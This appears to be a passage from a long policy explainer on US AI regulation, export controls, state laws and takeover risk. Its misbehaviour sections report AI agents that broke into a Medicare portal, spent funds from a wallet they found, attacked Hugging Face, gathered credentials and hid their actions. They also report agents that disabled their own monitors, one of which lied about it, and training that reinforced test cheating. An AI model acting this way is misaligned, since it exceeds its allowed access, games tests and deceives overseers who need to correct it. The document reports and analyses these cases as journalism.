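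The administration has loosened these controls as well as tightened them. In December 2025 Trump said he would let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers, with the US government taking 25% of the proceeds. He said the policy would support American jobs and manufacturing. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had defended sales of a weaker chip in July 2025 by arguing that Chinese developers who used American chips would come to depend on American technology.

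These sales are hard to reconcile with the race argument, because an official who thinks a few weeks of review would endanger the lead needs to explain why selling China more computing power would not. Bessent answered in November that the H200, which is not Nvidia's best chip, was still the most advanced one China could buy, and that Chinese companies had ordered few. He thought China was probably "many years behind" in making its own. If orders were that low, the sales have done little either to help China catch up or to make it dependent on American chips.

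Policy has since moved towards the safety-first side's position. On 16 November the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. American supporters of chip exports, and Chinese commentators quoted by Asia Times, argue that such curbs only push Chinese companies to become self-sufficient. They may be right in the long run, but new chip factories take years to build, and controls could slow China down in the meantime. The case for controls is therefore strongest if dangerous AI is only a few years away.

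### Agreements and the use of a lead

An agreement with China could provide more time than export controls, but only if each side could check that the other was complying. Supporters of a treaty point out that training a frontier model takes huge numbers of chips, which inspectors could count. Sceptics answer that China could hide a data centre, and that better methods keep reducing the number of chips needed to train a given model. The second objection is harder to answer, because inspectors would have to look for ever smaller sites.

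Some people have compared the new incident channel to the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963. The two governments took another 24 years to sign a treaty that let inspectors visit each other's missile sites. Judging by that precedent, the new channel doesn't mean that inspections are close, though it may still prevent a misunderstanding in an emergency.

People on the safety-first side also argue that a lead is useful only if the leader uses some of it to improve safety. AISI describes the gap in hacking ability as time for defenders to use the best closed models to fix weaknesses before attackers can download something similar. That time may be short. In a controlled test by Epoch AI, GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six versions of Firefox for about $1,000 each by studying security fixes that had not yet reached users.

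Bessent draws a different conclusion from the same threat. He told CNBC that the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks was for American companies to keep their technological lead. On this view, time spent on reviews weakens the defence. But a better model protects a hospital or power company only after someone has used it to find and fix the flaws in their systems. If the American lead in cybersecurity is six months, a two-week review before public release would still leave more than five months for that work, and defenders could start sooner if the developer gave them early access.

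Some forms of oversight would protect the lead. If Chinese spies stole an American company's newest model, the gap would close immediately, no matter how fast the company had built it. Amodei's June plan would require developers to guard against theft, and outside auditors could test whether they did. People who care mainly about staying ahead of China have as much reason to support that rule as people who fear the models themselves.

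## Are the warnings of catastrophe credible?

When President Trump called the warnings about AI a hoax in September 2026, he was denying that AI would take over. *Trump phoned Jensen Huang onstage at the All-In Summit* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he told Huang "the robots will not be taking over". Huang answered, "We're not going to let that happen, sir", which promises to prevent a takeover but gives no reason to think one impossible. Critics usually use "doomer" to mock predictions of a takeover, but some officials have used mocking phrases that also cover people who have never predicted extinction. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* quotes JD Vance dismissing "hand-wringing about safety" and David Sacks attacking a "doomer industrial complex".

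The warnings combine three claims:

- AI models already do things their developers did not intend.
- People could use AI to do great harm.
- AI could escape human control and cause human extinction.

Evidence for one of these does not prove the next. A model could cheat on tests but be useless to a terrorist, or help a terrorist but never resist its owner. Trump could be right that there will be no takeover even if models misbehave every day.

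### Models that misbehave

After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI set up a public page listing cases of misalignment, in which a model acts in ways its developer did not authorise and would not have wanted. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the page listed 19 cases by 16 October. Most happened in May or June, but OpenAI took months to discover or disclose them. One model downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website that had at first refused its request. Another found a cryptocurrency wallet and spent money from it to finish a task, after reasoning that the funds were "effectively abandoned".

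In Australia, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a Medicare statistics portal on 19 June and retrieved data that was not public. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, but the company did not email the agency that runs Medicare until 10 September, 83 days after the breach, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The agency noticed the email a day later. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records, so the known harm was small. The delay is more worrying, because people cannot stop an agent if they do not know it is misbehaving.

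Nobody can calculate an incident rate from the 19 cases. OpenAI found the Medicare breach in a review of "billions" of runs, which suggests that serious incidents are rare, but the review may have missed some. Fortune (2026) reported in September that outside researchers had found more activity by OpenAI's agents, including nearly 30 edits to a chemistry wiki built by a high school teacher. Other developers have similar problems. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes 21 cases from Anthropic's reports on its recent models, and leaves out tests designed to provoke misbehaviour.

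The companies offer fairly mundane explanations. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought* reports that both largely blamed small operational mistakes and tasks that were too hard or impossible. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that the test its agents were taking had 898 tasks, 198 of which none of its models had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another. Many agents misunderstood how the test would be marked, so they kept attacking Hugging Face for days after finding the answers, which did not improve their scores.

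These explanations are only partly reassuring. Yoshua Bengio argued that when a scoring program misses cheating, it rewards the cheating and makes it more likely next time. OpenAI found that complex cheating had become more common during one of the model's training runs, and that training had reinforced it. Other companies also train models by rewarding high scores, so the problem may not be limited to OpenAI.

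In October two more OpenAI agents weakened the systems that monitored them, and one falsely told its user that it had not. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reported that the company suggested "benign" over-persistence as a possible cause but did not yet have a "satisfying explanation". The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) reported that OpenAI had not ruled out a tendency to evade monitoring. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems* called similar behaviour "the most classic alignment failure of all", because the models got around their restrictions to finish their tasks.

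Better monitoring could help settle which explanation is right, but one source of evidence is getting weaker. Developers read a model's written reasoning for signs of bad intentions. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI found that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra, its new flagship model, revealed substantially less about potential misbehaviour.

### People who misuse them

In October 2025, attackers were mostly adding AI to methods they already used, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI details expanding efforts to disrupt malicious use of AI* (2025). The evidence of danger became much stronger in 2026, when Britain's AI Security Institute found that frontier models could help unskilled people carry out extensive cyberattacks.

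Models also found weaknesses that human experts had missed. In July, Anthropic described in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* how its Mythos Preview model, working with one researcher, had found an attack on HAWK, a proposed American standard for digital signatures meant to resist forgery even by quantum computers. Experts had already reviewed HAWK for two years. The work took 60 hours and cost about $100,000. HAWK's designers withdrew the proposal the next day. In December, Anthropic and OpenAI jointly said that they had restricted access to further cryptographic findings, which they said posed no immediate threat to the public.

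These findings show that models have dangerous capabilities, but not that criminals have used them. Nobody had deployed HAWK, so finding the flaw early probably prevented harm. A catastrophe would also require someone who wanted to cause one and could both get a capable enough model and defeat the defences. But this claim doesn't depend on AI having goals of its own, so even someone who dismisses stories about robots has to take it seriously.

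Forecasters consider the warnings credible. In May and June 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel how likely AI was to cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage before the end of 2050. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives median answers of 62% for experts and 70% for superforecasters, people with unusually good records of predicting world events. These figures are weak evidence about the risk of extinction, because an event that killed 50 people would count.

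A cluster of failures in November 2026 shows how easily people can mistake technical failures for an attack. Within a week, outages hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the National Security Agency, and a network fault grounded flights across the country. The government and the companies said there was no evidence that the outages were connected or caused by a cyberattack, according to the Associated Press' *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*. AI may have played an indirect part, because organisations were rushing to fix flaws that AI had found, and hurried fixes can cause faults.

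### Loss of control

For AI to cause extinction by escaping human control, someone would have to build an AI capable of overpowering humanity, its goals would have to conflict with people's survival, and people would have to fail to stop it.

The Hugging Face attack gives some support to people who fear this. OpenAI reported that some agents stopped working on their own tasks and began collecting passwords and access that might be useful to the whole group. Researchers had long predicted this tendency, which they call instrumental convergence. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources, so AIs with very different goals may all seek them. Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Report Says Its Network Was Hacked by Its Own Rogue AI* (2026) adds that some agents tried to hide what they were doing.

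Other details of the attack count against the warnings. The agents wanted answers to a test, they got in one another's way, and OpenAI began shutting down the runs once it understood what was happening. OpenAI called the attack a "warning shot" and wrote that capable agents could now take dangerous actions "that no human directed", but it did not say that the agents could survive a determined attempt to stop them.

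Nobody has a tested model for turning such evidence into a probability of extinction. Astronomers can estimate the risk from asteroids because they can count craters and track the asteroids still in orbit. No comparable record exists for AI, so people have to guess the probability of each step and multiply the guesses. The table shows two sets of made-up guesses. Each is the probability of a step if the earlier ones have happened.

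| Step | Less worried person | More worried person |
|---|---|---|
| Someone builds an AI capable of overpowering humanity | 80% | 90% |
| Its goals conflict with human survival | 30% | 60% |
| People fail to stop it | 30% | 60% |
| The result is extinction, not a lesser disaster | 50% | 70% |
| All four | 3.6% | 22.7% |

The two people never differ by more than a factor of two on any step, but their final answers differ by a factor of six. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) accepts that nobody has an "objective" probability of doom, but argues that experts' estimates are still useful for setting policy. The lack of a tested model is an equally good reason to distrust precise figures and claims that the risk is zero.

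### What experts estimate

The largest published survey dates from the autumn of 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports its answers from 2,778 researchers who had published at six leading AI venues, 15% of those contacted. The survey asked 1,321 of these researchers how likely AI was to cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The median answer was 5%, but some very high answers raised the mean to 16.2%.

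A different group of 661 researchers answered a question about the same outcome, but only if it resulted from humans being unable to control AI. This is one of the ways AI could cause extinction, so it cannot be more likely than extinction from AI overall. Yet the median answer was higher, at 10%. The wording clearly affected the answers, so the survey is better evidence that many researchers take the risk seriously than that the risk is 5%.

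Despite concern about the risk, respondents also disagreed on how fast AI should progress. About 35% said slower progress over the next five years would make them more optimistic about humanity's future, while 38% preferred faster progress.

AI Impacts' *FAQ* says that the group repeated the survey in 2024, but it had not yet published the results when it wrote the page. Smaller surveys since then show how much the results depend on who answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) asked the audience at a Harvard event a similar question, and the median answer was about 50%. People who attend an event about extinction are likely to be more worried than most. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) asked 241 AI models. Their median answer was 10%, and their answers varied far less than those of human experts.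 Companies train models on much of the same writing, so the 241 answers are not independent.

| Who answered | What they were asked about | Median |
|---|---|---|
| 1,321 AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment caused by AI | 5% |
| 661 AI researchers, 2023 | The same, through loss of control | 10% |
| Audience at a Harvard event | Nearly the same as the 1,321 researchers | About 50% |
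| 241 AI models, 2026 | The same as the 1,321 researchers | 10% |

People who work on AI safety often give higher estimates than the researchers' median, and several of the most alarming forecasts of 2026 came from inside the industry. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, put the risk of extinction within a decade above 10%, though he considers current models low-risk. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (Klainerman, 2026) reports that Marcus Williams of OpenAI gave a figure of 70% within three years if there was no regulation or coordinated slowdown. In November Paul Christiano warned of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", according to Forbes Australia's account of the Hinton Lectures. He gave much the same reason as Bengio, that models are learning to game the tests used to train them. A takeover would not necessarily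 kill everyone, so his warning is not directly comparable with Hubinger's.

These people know more about frontier models than almost anyone else. But people who already feared AI were more likely to choose careers in AI safety, so their estimates are not a fair sample of expert opinion.

### Why experts disagree

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 people with training or experience in AI and found two broad outlooks. Some saw AI as a tool that people could control and turn off, while others saw future AI as an agent that might develop its own drives, such as self-preservation. Even so, 77% of respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

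People who were less worried tended to know less about AI safety research. Only 21% of the whole sample knew instrumental convergence well or fairly well. Of the people familiar with scalable oversight, the study of how to supervise AIs more capable than their supervisors, 15% agreed that "we can always just turn off" a badly behaved AI, compared with 41% of the rest. Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the research.

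The evidence for this is weak. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and disagreeing that people overstate the risks was only 0.23, so one accounts for about 5% of the variation in the other. Fear of AI may also lead people to read more about it. When Field gave respondents a short passage about AI risk, their opinions barely changed, though a brief reading is a limited test. About one in ten of the people he emailed responded, and most of the safety researchers who did came from the fellowship programme that funded the study.

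The question about turning AI off has since become easier to study. OpenAI stopped its agents in July, which supports the people who see AI as a tool. But people also have to know when to turn AI off. One of OpenAI's teams had seen agents exchanging messages without permission in late May, and the company's leaders did not grasp what this meant for almost two months.

### Past alarms and forecasts

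Some earlier alarms look exaggerated now. In February 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2, a language model far weaker than today's, because it feared people would use it to produce fake news and spam. It released the model that November, after finding no strong evidence of misuse. Companies also kept developing AI after the March 2023 letter calling for a pause, and no catastrophe followed.

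*Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) argued more broadly that people should become more sceptical that a catastrophe was near, because after 60 years of warnings, neither AI that recursively improves itself nor AI that strategically works against people had appeared. This reasoning is sound, but by the same logic, agents that conceal their actions and weaken their monitoring in 2026 are at least weak evidence for a catastrophe.

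A clean record is also weaker evidence against a small risk than it seems. Suppose each of ten generations of models had a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance of avoiding one through all ten would be 0.99^10, or about 90%, so a clean record would be likely even though the danger was real. If the risk were 20% each time, that chance would be only about 11%. The record is therefore good evidence against very high estimates of the risk from past models, but not against low ones, and future models will be more capable.

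Forecasts of what AI can do, by contrast, have mostly been too low. Respondents to the 2023 survey expected AI to need 27 years to solve a problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems, which are famous questions in mathematics. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the company's AI, Claude, to prove one of them, the Riemann hypothesis. The community behind Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof, certified the result as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

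In October 2026, the AI writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of forecasts in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts did better, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count the two companies had reached $100 billion by July. Todd himself expected models to score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, by the end of the year, but they had scored 94% by September.

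These results weaken one argument for complacency, that dangerous AI must be decades away. They do not show that AI will be dangerous when it arrives, because someone can correctly predict that a model will pass a mathematics test and still be wrong about whether it will obey people. Company leaders forecast progress fairly well but disagree about the risk.

Forecasters can also change their minds. By spring 2026, the median superforecaster expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success by 2028, two years earlier than the median expert expected, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*.

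### When a delay is worth its cost

A policy does not need to wait for agreement about the risk. A delay is worth its cost if

d × L > B

where d is the drop in the probability of catastrophe, L is the loss a catastrophe would cause, and B is the benefit people give up by waiting. The drop depends on how likely the catastrophe was to begin with and how much of that risk the delay removes.

Suppose that faster AI progress would save 2 million lives a year, so a three-month delay would result in 500,000 more deaths. The table shows the calculation for two people who accept that figure. One starts from the 5% median in the 2023 survey, and the other from 0.4%, roughly the median that superforecasters gave for extinction from AI by 2100 in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament.

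| | Higher estimate | Lower estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of extinction without the delay | 5% | 0.4% |
| Share of that risk the delay removes | 1 in 50 | 1 in 100 |
| Drop in the probability (d) | 0.1 percentage points | 0.004 percentage points |
| Expected lives saved (d × 8 billion) | 8 million | 320,000 |
| Lives lost by waiting (B) | 500,000 | 500,000 |
| Is the delay worth it? | Yes | No |

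The person with the lower estimate would change their mind if the delay removed one-fiftieth of the risk instead of one-hundredth, because it would then save 640,000 lives. So two people who agree on the chance of extinction can still disagree about a delay if only one of them expects companies to use the time well.

The sum also leaves out future generations. Counting them makes L enormous, so that even a tiny drop in the risk would justify a long delay. Many people distrust a method that lets a guess about a very small probability outweigh deaths they can be fairly sure of. The sum also omits the possibility that AI might help prevent other disasters, such as a pandemic, which would strengthen the case against delay.

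The share of the risk that a delay removes may be the hardest number to estimate. For example, Anthropic made security repairs while delaying its next model, and nobody knows how much those repairs reduced the chance of a catastrophe.

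## Labels in the fight over state laws and preemption

In August 2024, while experts still disagreed about the risk from AI, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill meant to prevent catastrophes caused by frontier models. Some opponents called its backers doomers. Members of Congress have since argued over whether states should be able to pass such laws.

### What SB 1047 required

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced the bill in February 2024. The final text, archived in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million to train. Their developers had to:

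- publish a safety plan and follow it
- be able to shut down every copy of the model they controlled
- hold back any model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm
- hire an outside auditor every year
- report safety incidents to the state's attorney general within 72 hours

"Critical harm" included mass casualties from a biological or nuclear weapon, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that did at least $500 million in damage.

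Opponents attacked the bill's backers as well as its contents. *The Endgame of California's Anti-AI Bill*, a post in the newsletter From the New World, blamed "unscientific Doomer billionaires" who funded the Center for AI Safety, one of the bill's co-sponsors. Fortune (2024) reported that Garry Tan, who runs the startup investor Y Combinator, wrote "EA just doing EA things" in response to a list of supporters who had links to effective altruism (EA). Reason's headline, *California Lawmakers Face Backlash Over Doomsday-Driven AI Bill*, also attributed the bill to doomsday fears.

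There was some truth in this claim. The Center for AI Safety had organised the 2023 statement on extinction, and Astral Codex Ten credited many of the bill's specifics to the centre and two other co-sponsors, Encode Justice and Economic Security Project Action. But Wiener told Semafor that he had also discussed the bill with OpenAI before drafting it. Three of the bill's backers, including Wiener, told Lovely that they were far more focused on catastrophes short of extinction (*California's AI Safety Bill Is a Mask-Off Moment for the Industry*, 2024).

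Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, made the charge more politely in a letter published by House Science Committee Democrats (2024). She wrote that the bill was skewed towards "hypothetical existential risks" and neglected proven harms such as discrimination. In *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*, Wiener (2024) complained that opponents dismissed his supporters as "doomers", and listed nine other California bills on deepfakes, discrimination and similar harms. Wiener had used a hostile label too, and Andreessen Horowitz (2024) objected to his "characterization of us as fearmongers".

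### Which objections changed the bill

Wiener amended SB 1047 several times. The table compares the main objections with the bill's wording and draws partly on Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California’s AI safety bill* (2024).

| Objection | Was it accurate? | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Developers would have to guarantee that nobody could misuse their models | No. The bill asked for "reasonable assurance" and said this did not mean certainty | The standard became "reasonable care" |
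| Developers could go to jail for failing to foresee misuse | No. Perjury requires a statement the person knows is false | Wiener removed the perjury clause |
| The shutdown rule would destroy open-source AI | Unclear, because one clause did not mention who controlled the model | The rule covered only models the developer controlled |
| The bill would reach startups | Not at first, but it could have as computing became cheaper | Wiener added the $100 million cost test |
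| The state could punish a company before any harm occurred | Yes | Penalties required harm or an imminent threat |
| The bill was about far-fetched threats of extinction | No. It covered much smaller disasters | Nothing |

Some criticism of the bill's drafting was justified. In *A Heated California Debate Offers Lessons for AI Safety Governance*, Kohler and Klaus (2024) described the perjury penalties as arguably unnecessary and some of the legal language as unfamiliar. Andreessen Horowitz was also right that the bill did not limit its duties to companies with a connection to California. Wiener told Lofgren that it applied to companies doing business in the state, but the final text's definition of a developer contains no such condition.

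Other claims do not match the final text. Andreessen Horowitz wrote that anyone who modified a covered model would be subject to the law, but in the version that passed, a company that adapted someone else's model became a developer only if it spent more than $10 million on the work. Brookings understated the attorney general's power when it wrote that the attorney general could sue only once critical harm was imminent or had occurred. That limit applied to penalties, but the attorney general could still ask a court to order a company to comply before any harm, as Anthropic (2024) pointed out in a letter to Governor Gavin Newsom.

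The limit on penalties came from Anthropic, which had asked for it in July. In August the company told Newsom that the amended bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", although it was not certain. It blamed some of the opposition on the bill's supporters, who it thought had been slow to remove unnecessary burdens.

The amendments therefore addressed objections about liability, cost and open-source models, but not the objection that the threat itself was imaginary. NetChoice's *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024) still called the harms "theoretical", on the grounds that nobody had yet used a model to cause mass casualties.

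### Newsom's veto

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, but he did not endorse the charge against its supporters. In his veto message, Newsom (2024) disagreed with people who said "there's no problem here to solve", and wrote that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting. He objected mainly that the bill singled out large, expensive models. He argued that smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that the bill did not consider whether a system was used for risky purposes.

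Mowshowitz did not believe this explanation, arguing that Newsom would have been even more likely to veto a bill that covered more models, and suggested that the real reasons were lobbying, fear for the industry or Newsom's presidential ambitions. There is evidence for the first two. Transformer's *Gavin Newsom has caved to the billionaires*, an opinion piece, noted that Andreessen Horowitz had hired a confidant of Newsom's as a lobbyist and that Nancy Pelosi, the former House speaker, had called the bill "ill informed". The Los Angeles Times' *Careful not to stifle innovation, Newsom hesitates on major tech bills* (2024) reported that Newsom had told a technology conference that month, "I want to maintain our dominance". Thad Kousser, a political scientist, offered KQED the simpler explanation that a governor who could not judge the technical arguments may have thought a veto was safer.

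The "doomer" charge may have made it easier for Democrats to oppose a safety bill. But the people who made the charge were often also lobbying, so nobody can separate the effect of the charge from that of the lobbying.

### SB 53 compared with SB 1047

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts to advise the state on frontier models. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who had opposed SB 1047, was one of the group's leaders. Wiener drew on the group's report for a new bill, SB 53, and Newsom signed it exactly a year after the veto. The table compares the final text of SB 1047 with the new law, using AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

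| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (law) |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million in training costs | Over 10^26 operations |
| Companies covered | Any developer of such a model | Mainly developers with annual revenue above $500 million |
| Harms | Mass casualties, or at least $500 million in damage | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage |
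| Safety plan | Publish and follow | Publish and follow |
| Dangerous models | No release if the risk is unreasonable | Release allowed, with a published report on the model |
| Shutdown | Developer must be able to do it | No rule |
| Outside audit | Every year from 2026 | No rule |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Largest penalty | 10% of the cost of the computing used for training, then 30% | $1 million per violation |

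If a company spent $1 billion on computing to train a model, SB 1047 would have allowed a penalty of up to $100 million for a first violation that caused harm. SB 53 caps the penalty at $1 million per violation.

SB 53 still regulates by size, the flaw Newsom had emphasised in SB 1047. It defines frontier models by the computation used to train them, and its revenue test exempts small companies from most duties even if their models are dangerous. Brookings estimated that it covered only five to eight companies. Newsom's objection therefore does not explain why he signed SB 53 after vetoing SB 1047. A better explanation is that SB 53 had lighter duties and penalties and came from a drafting process he had started himself.

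Legislators also kept the subject that had attracted the "doomer" label. SB 53 lists a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user" as a source of catastrophic risk. Legislators removed the audits, the shutdown rule and the ban on releasing dangerous models, the provisions that would have cost companies the most. If they had been trying to escape the label, they would probably have removed the part about evading control, which sounds the most like science fiction.

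One change, in the bill's sponsors, does fit the idea that the label mattered. The California Legislature listed Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project as sponsors of SB 53, and no longer the Center for AI Safety. Wiener may have wanted a less controversial sponsor, or the centre may have had other priorities.

The bill became weaker even after its opponents had lost their best-known target. A California State Assembly analysis from July 2025 describes a version that required outside audits from 2030, a requirement the final law lacks. The Assembly's September analysis shows that late amendments cut the largest penalty from $10 million to $1 million and limited some kinds of reportable incident to those that caused harm.

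OpenAI's accident in July 2026, in which its agents attacked Hugging Face, shows why that narrowing matters. Under SB 1047, a model acting without a user's request could count as a safety incident if this increased the risk of critical harm. Under SB 53, loss of control counts only if it kills or injures someone, and the attack is not known to have hurt anyone. California could still require a report if the agents had deceived OpenAI in a way that materially increased the risk of catastrophe, but OpenAI would first have to judge that they had.

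### The moratorium and the split on the right

Three months before Newsom signed SB 53, Congress came close to making such laws unenforceable. In May 2025 House Republicans passed a budget bill that barred states from enforcing most laws regulating AI for ten years. In the Senate, Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, tied the ban to federal broadband money. Supporters argued that companies could not follow 50 sets of rules and still stay ahead of China.

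The hands-off side expected Republicans to agree because most wanted fewer rules for business, but the moratorium took power from states and offered no federal protection in return. Seventeen Republican governors, led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, asked Congress to remove it. Senator Marsha Blackburn had reason to object because her state, Tennessee, had passed a law in 2024 to protect musicians from AI copies of their voices. Josh Hawley and Steve Bannon opposed the moratorium because they distrusted technology companies.

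Blackburn briefly accepted a compromise with Cruz that shortened the moratorium to five years and exempted some laws on child safety and people's likenesses. She withdrew her support a day later, saying the wording could let "Big Tech" exploit "kids, creators, and conservatives". Her objection did not depend on believing that AI might cause a catastrophe. Amodei, who does believe that, also opposed the moratorium, because it would have stopped states from acting while Congress had no plan of its own.

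On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the moratorium. The vote was more lopsided than senators' views of the proposal. Cruz lacked the votes he needed once Blackburn had withdrawn, so he joined the majority in striking his own proposal. Only Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, voted to keep it. Republican leaders also did not want a dispute over AI to delay a large tax and spending bill.

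Neither label would have helped anyone predict this result. Someone who counted accelerationists and doomers in the Senate would have expected dozens of votes for the moratorium and few against it. Many senators cared more about children, musicians or states' rights than about how fast frontier models should improve.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. Assemblymember Alex Bores and State Senator Andrew Gounardes, both Democrats, sponsored it. Like SB 1047, the bill would have barred companies from releasing a frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Penalties would have run up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

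Anjney Midha, then a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, called New York's RAISE Act "yet another stupid, stupid state level AI bill" and said it would hurt the United States while its adversaries raced ahead. His argument was about China and the number of state laws, not about whether the bill's sponsors were doomers. A political group backed by AI investors later spent money against Alex Bores, the bill's sponsor in the State Assembly, when he ran for Congress.

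Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025, after legislators agreed to replace much of it with language based on SB 53. The agreement removed the ban on releasing dangerous models and cut the largest penalties to $1 million and $3 million. New York kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, shorter than California's, and created an office in its financial regulator to oversee developers.

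Industry lobbying probably contributed to these changes, but so did SB 53. Companies that already had to follow California's law wanted New York's to match it, and Hochul could answer complaints about a patchwork of state rules with a common standard. The two states ended up with similar laws even though opponents had relied on the "doomer" charge much more in California.

### Trump's order and the courts

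Republicans tried again in November 2025. Quinlan (2025), in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*, reported that they were circulating new language to stop states from enforcing their AI laws. They hoped to attach it to the annual defence bill but failed. On 11 December Trump signed his order on a national framework for AI, in which he told the attorney general to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws and threatened to withhold federal broadband money from some states.

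A leaked draft of the order had criticized SB 53 as resting on a "purely speculative suspicion" that AI might pose a catastrophic risk, the same charge that the label "doomer" implies. Trump left that passage out of the final order, which instead singled out a Colorado law against discrimination by algorithms. He also told officials to exempt child safety from the federal law they would propose, which answered one of the objections that had defeated the moratorium.

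A president cannot cancel a state law by executive order, so the task force that the Justice Department created in January 2026 has to persuade judges that a state law conflicts with a federal statute or the Constitution. Because there is no broad federal AI statute, one of the more obvious arguments is that state AI laws burden trade between states too heavily.

Andreessen Horowitz had made that argument against SB 1047, citing opinions in a 2023 Supreme Court case about pork. The firm was right that most of the justices still supported weighing a law's burden on trade against its local benefits. But the court let stand California's ban on selling pork from pigs kept in small pens, even though almost all of the farms were in other states. A challenge to SB 53 would face the same precedent, and the law's modest penalties would make it harder to show that the burden was excessive.

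Trump's order did not stop states from acting. Hochul signed the RAISE Act about a week later, and by September 2026 three states had laws on frontier AI.

### What Congress offers in return for preemption

Proposals in Congress to override state laws have changed since the moratorium failed.

| Date | Proposal | Effect on state laws | Federal rules offered |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | House budget bill | Ten-year ban on enforcement | None |
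| June 2025 | Cruz and Blackburn's compromise | Five-year ban with exceptions | None |
| June 2026 | Draft by Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan | Preemption for three years | Existing federal programmes written into law |
| September 2026 | Senate negotiators' draft | Preemption | A duty of care for developers and a power to block unsafe models |

Obernolte is a California Republican and Trahan a Massachusetts Democrat. *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (Kelley, 2026) described their draft as an attempt to give existing programmes a legal basis. A safety group quoted in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) thought the draft did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI". The Senate draft went further; according to Stan, negotiators wanted to add a duty of care, which would make AI companies legally responsible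 for taking reasonable precautions.

Blackburn also shifted in March 2026, when she released her own draft bill to set federal rules for AI and override some state laws. The draft is consistent with what she said when she withdrew from the compromise, which was that Congress should protect people before it stopped states from doing so.

Supporters of preemption now offer more federal regulation because they failed to win preemption without it. Senators who want a single national standard may have to accept a federal power to block models, and those who want that power may have to give up state laws such as SB 53. California lawmakers prepared for federal action by writing SB 53 so that it does not apply where federal law preempts it. Companies can also meet its reporting duty by following a federal rule that California's emergency services office accepts as at least as strict.

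## Labels in the fight over federal review of models

While Congress argued over state laws, the Trump administration was deciding how closely the federal government should review frontier models. Its officials had mocked supporters of such reviews as doomers. By the autumn of 2026, they were reviewing frontier models before release, as long as the developers agreed.

### Biden's order and its repeal

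In Executive Order 14110, Joe Biden used the Korean War-era Defense Production Act to make developers of the largest models report their training runs and safety test results to the government. The order did not let officials block a model. Most of it instructed federal agencies, and AGORA, a database of AI laws, lists it in the entry *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* as applying mainly to the government.

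Republicans promised in their 2024 platform to repeal the order, which they said hindered innovation and imposed "Radical Leftwing ideas" on AI. The platform did not mention doomers. A familiar complaint about the left had therefore made AI oversight a partisan issue two years before Trump called the warnings a hoax.

Trump revoked the order in January 2025. That June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and said that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards", according to Platformer. The institute had never had the power to limit companies, because it tested only the models they chose to submit. CAISI kept doing this testing, and within a year the administration was relying on it.

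### Why Mythos alarmed officials

In the spring of 2026 Anthropic let about 50 companies use a preview of Mythos, which was so good at exploiting software flaws that officials saw it as a risk to national security. The White House objected when Anthropic planned to extend access to about 120.

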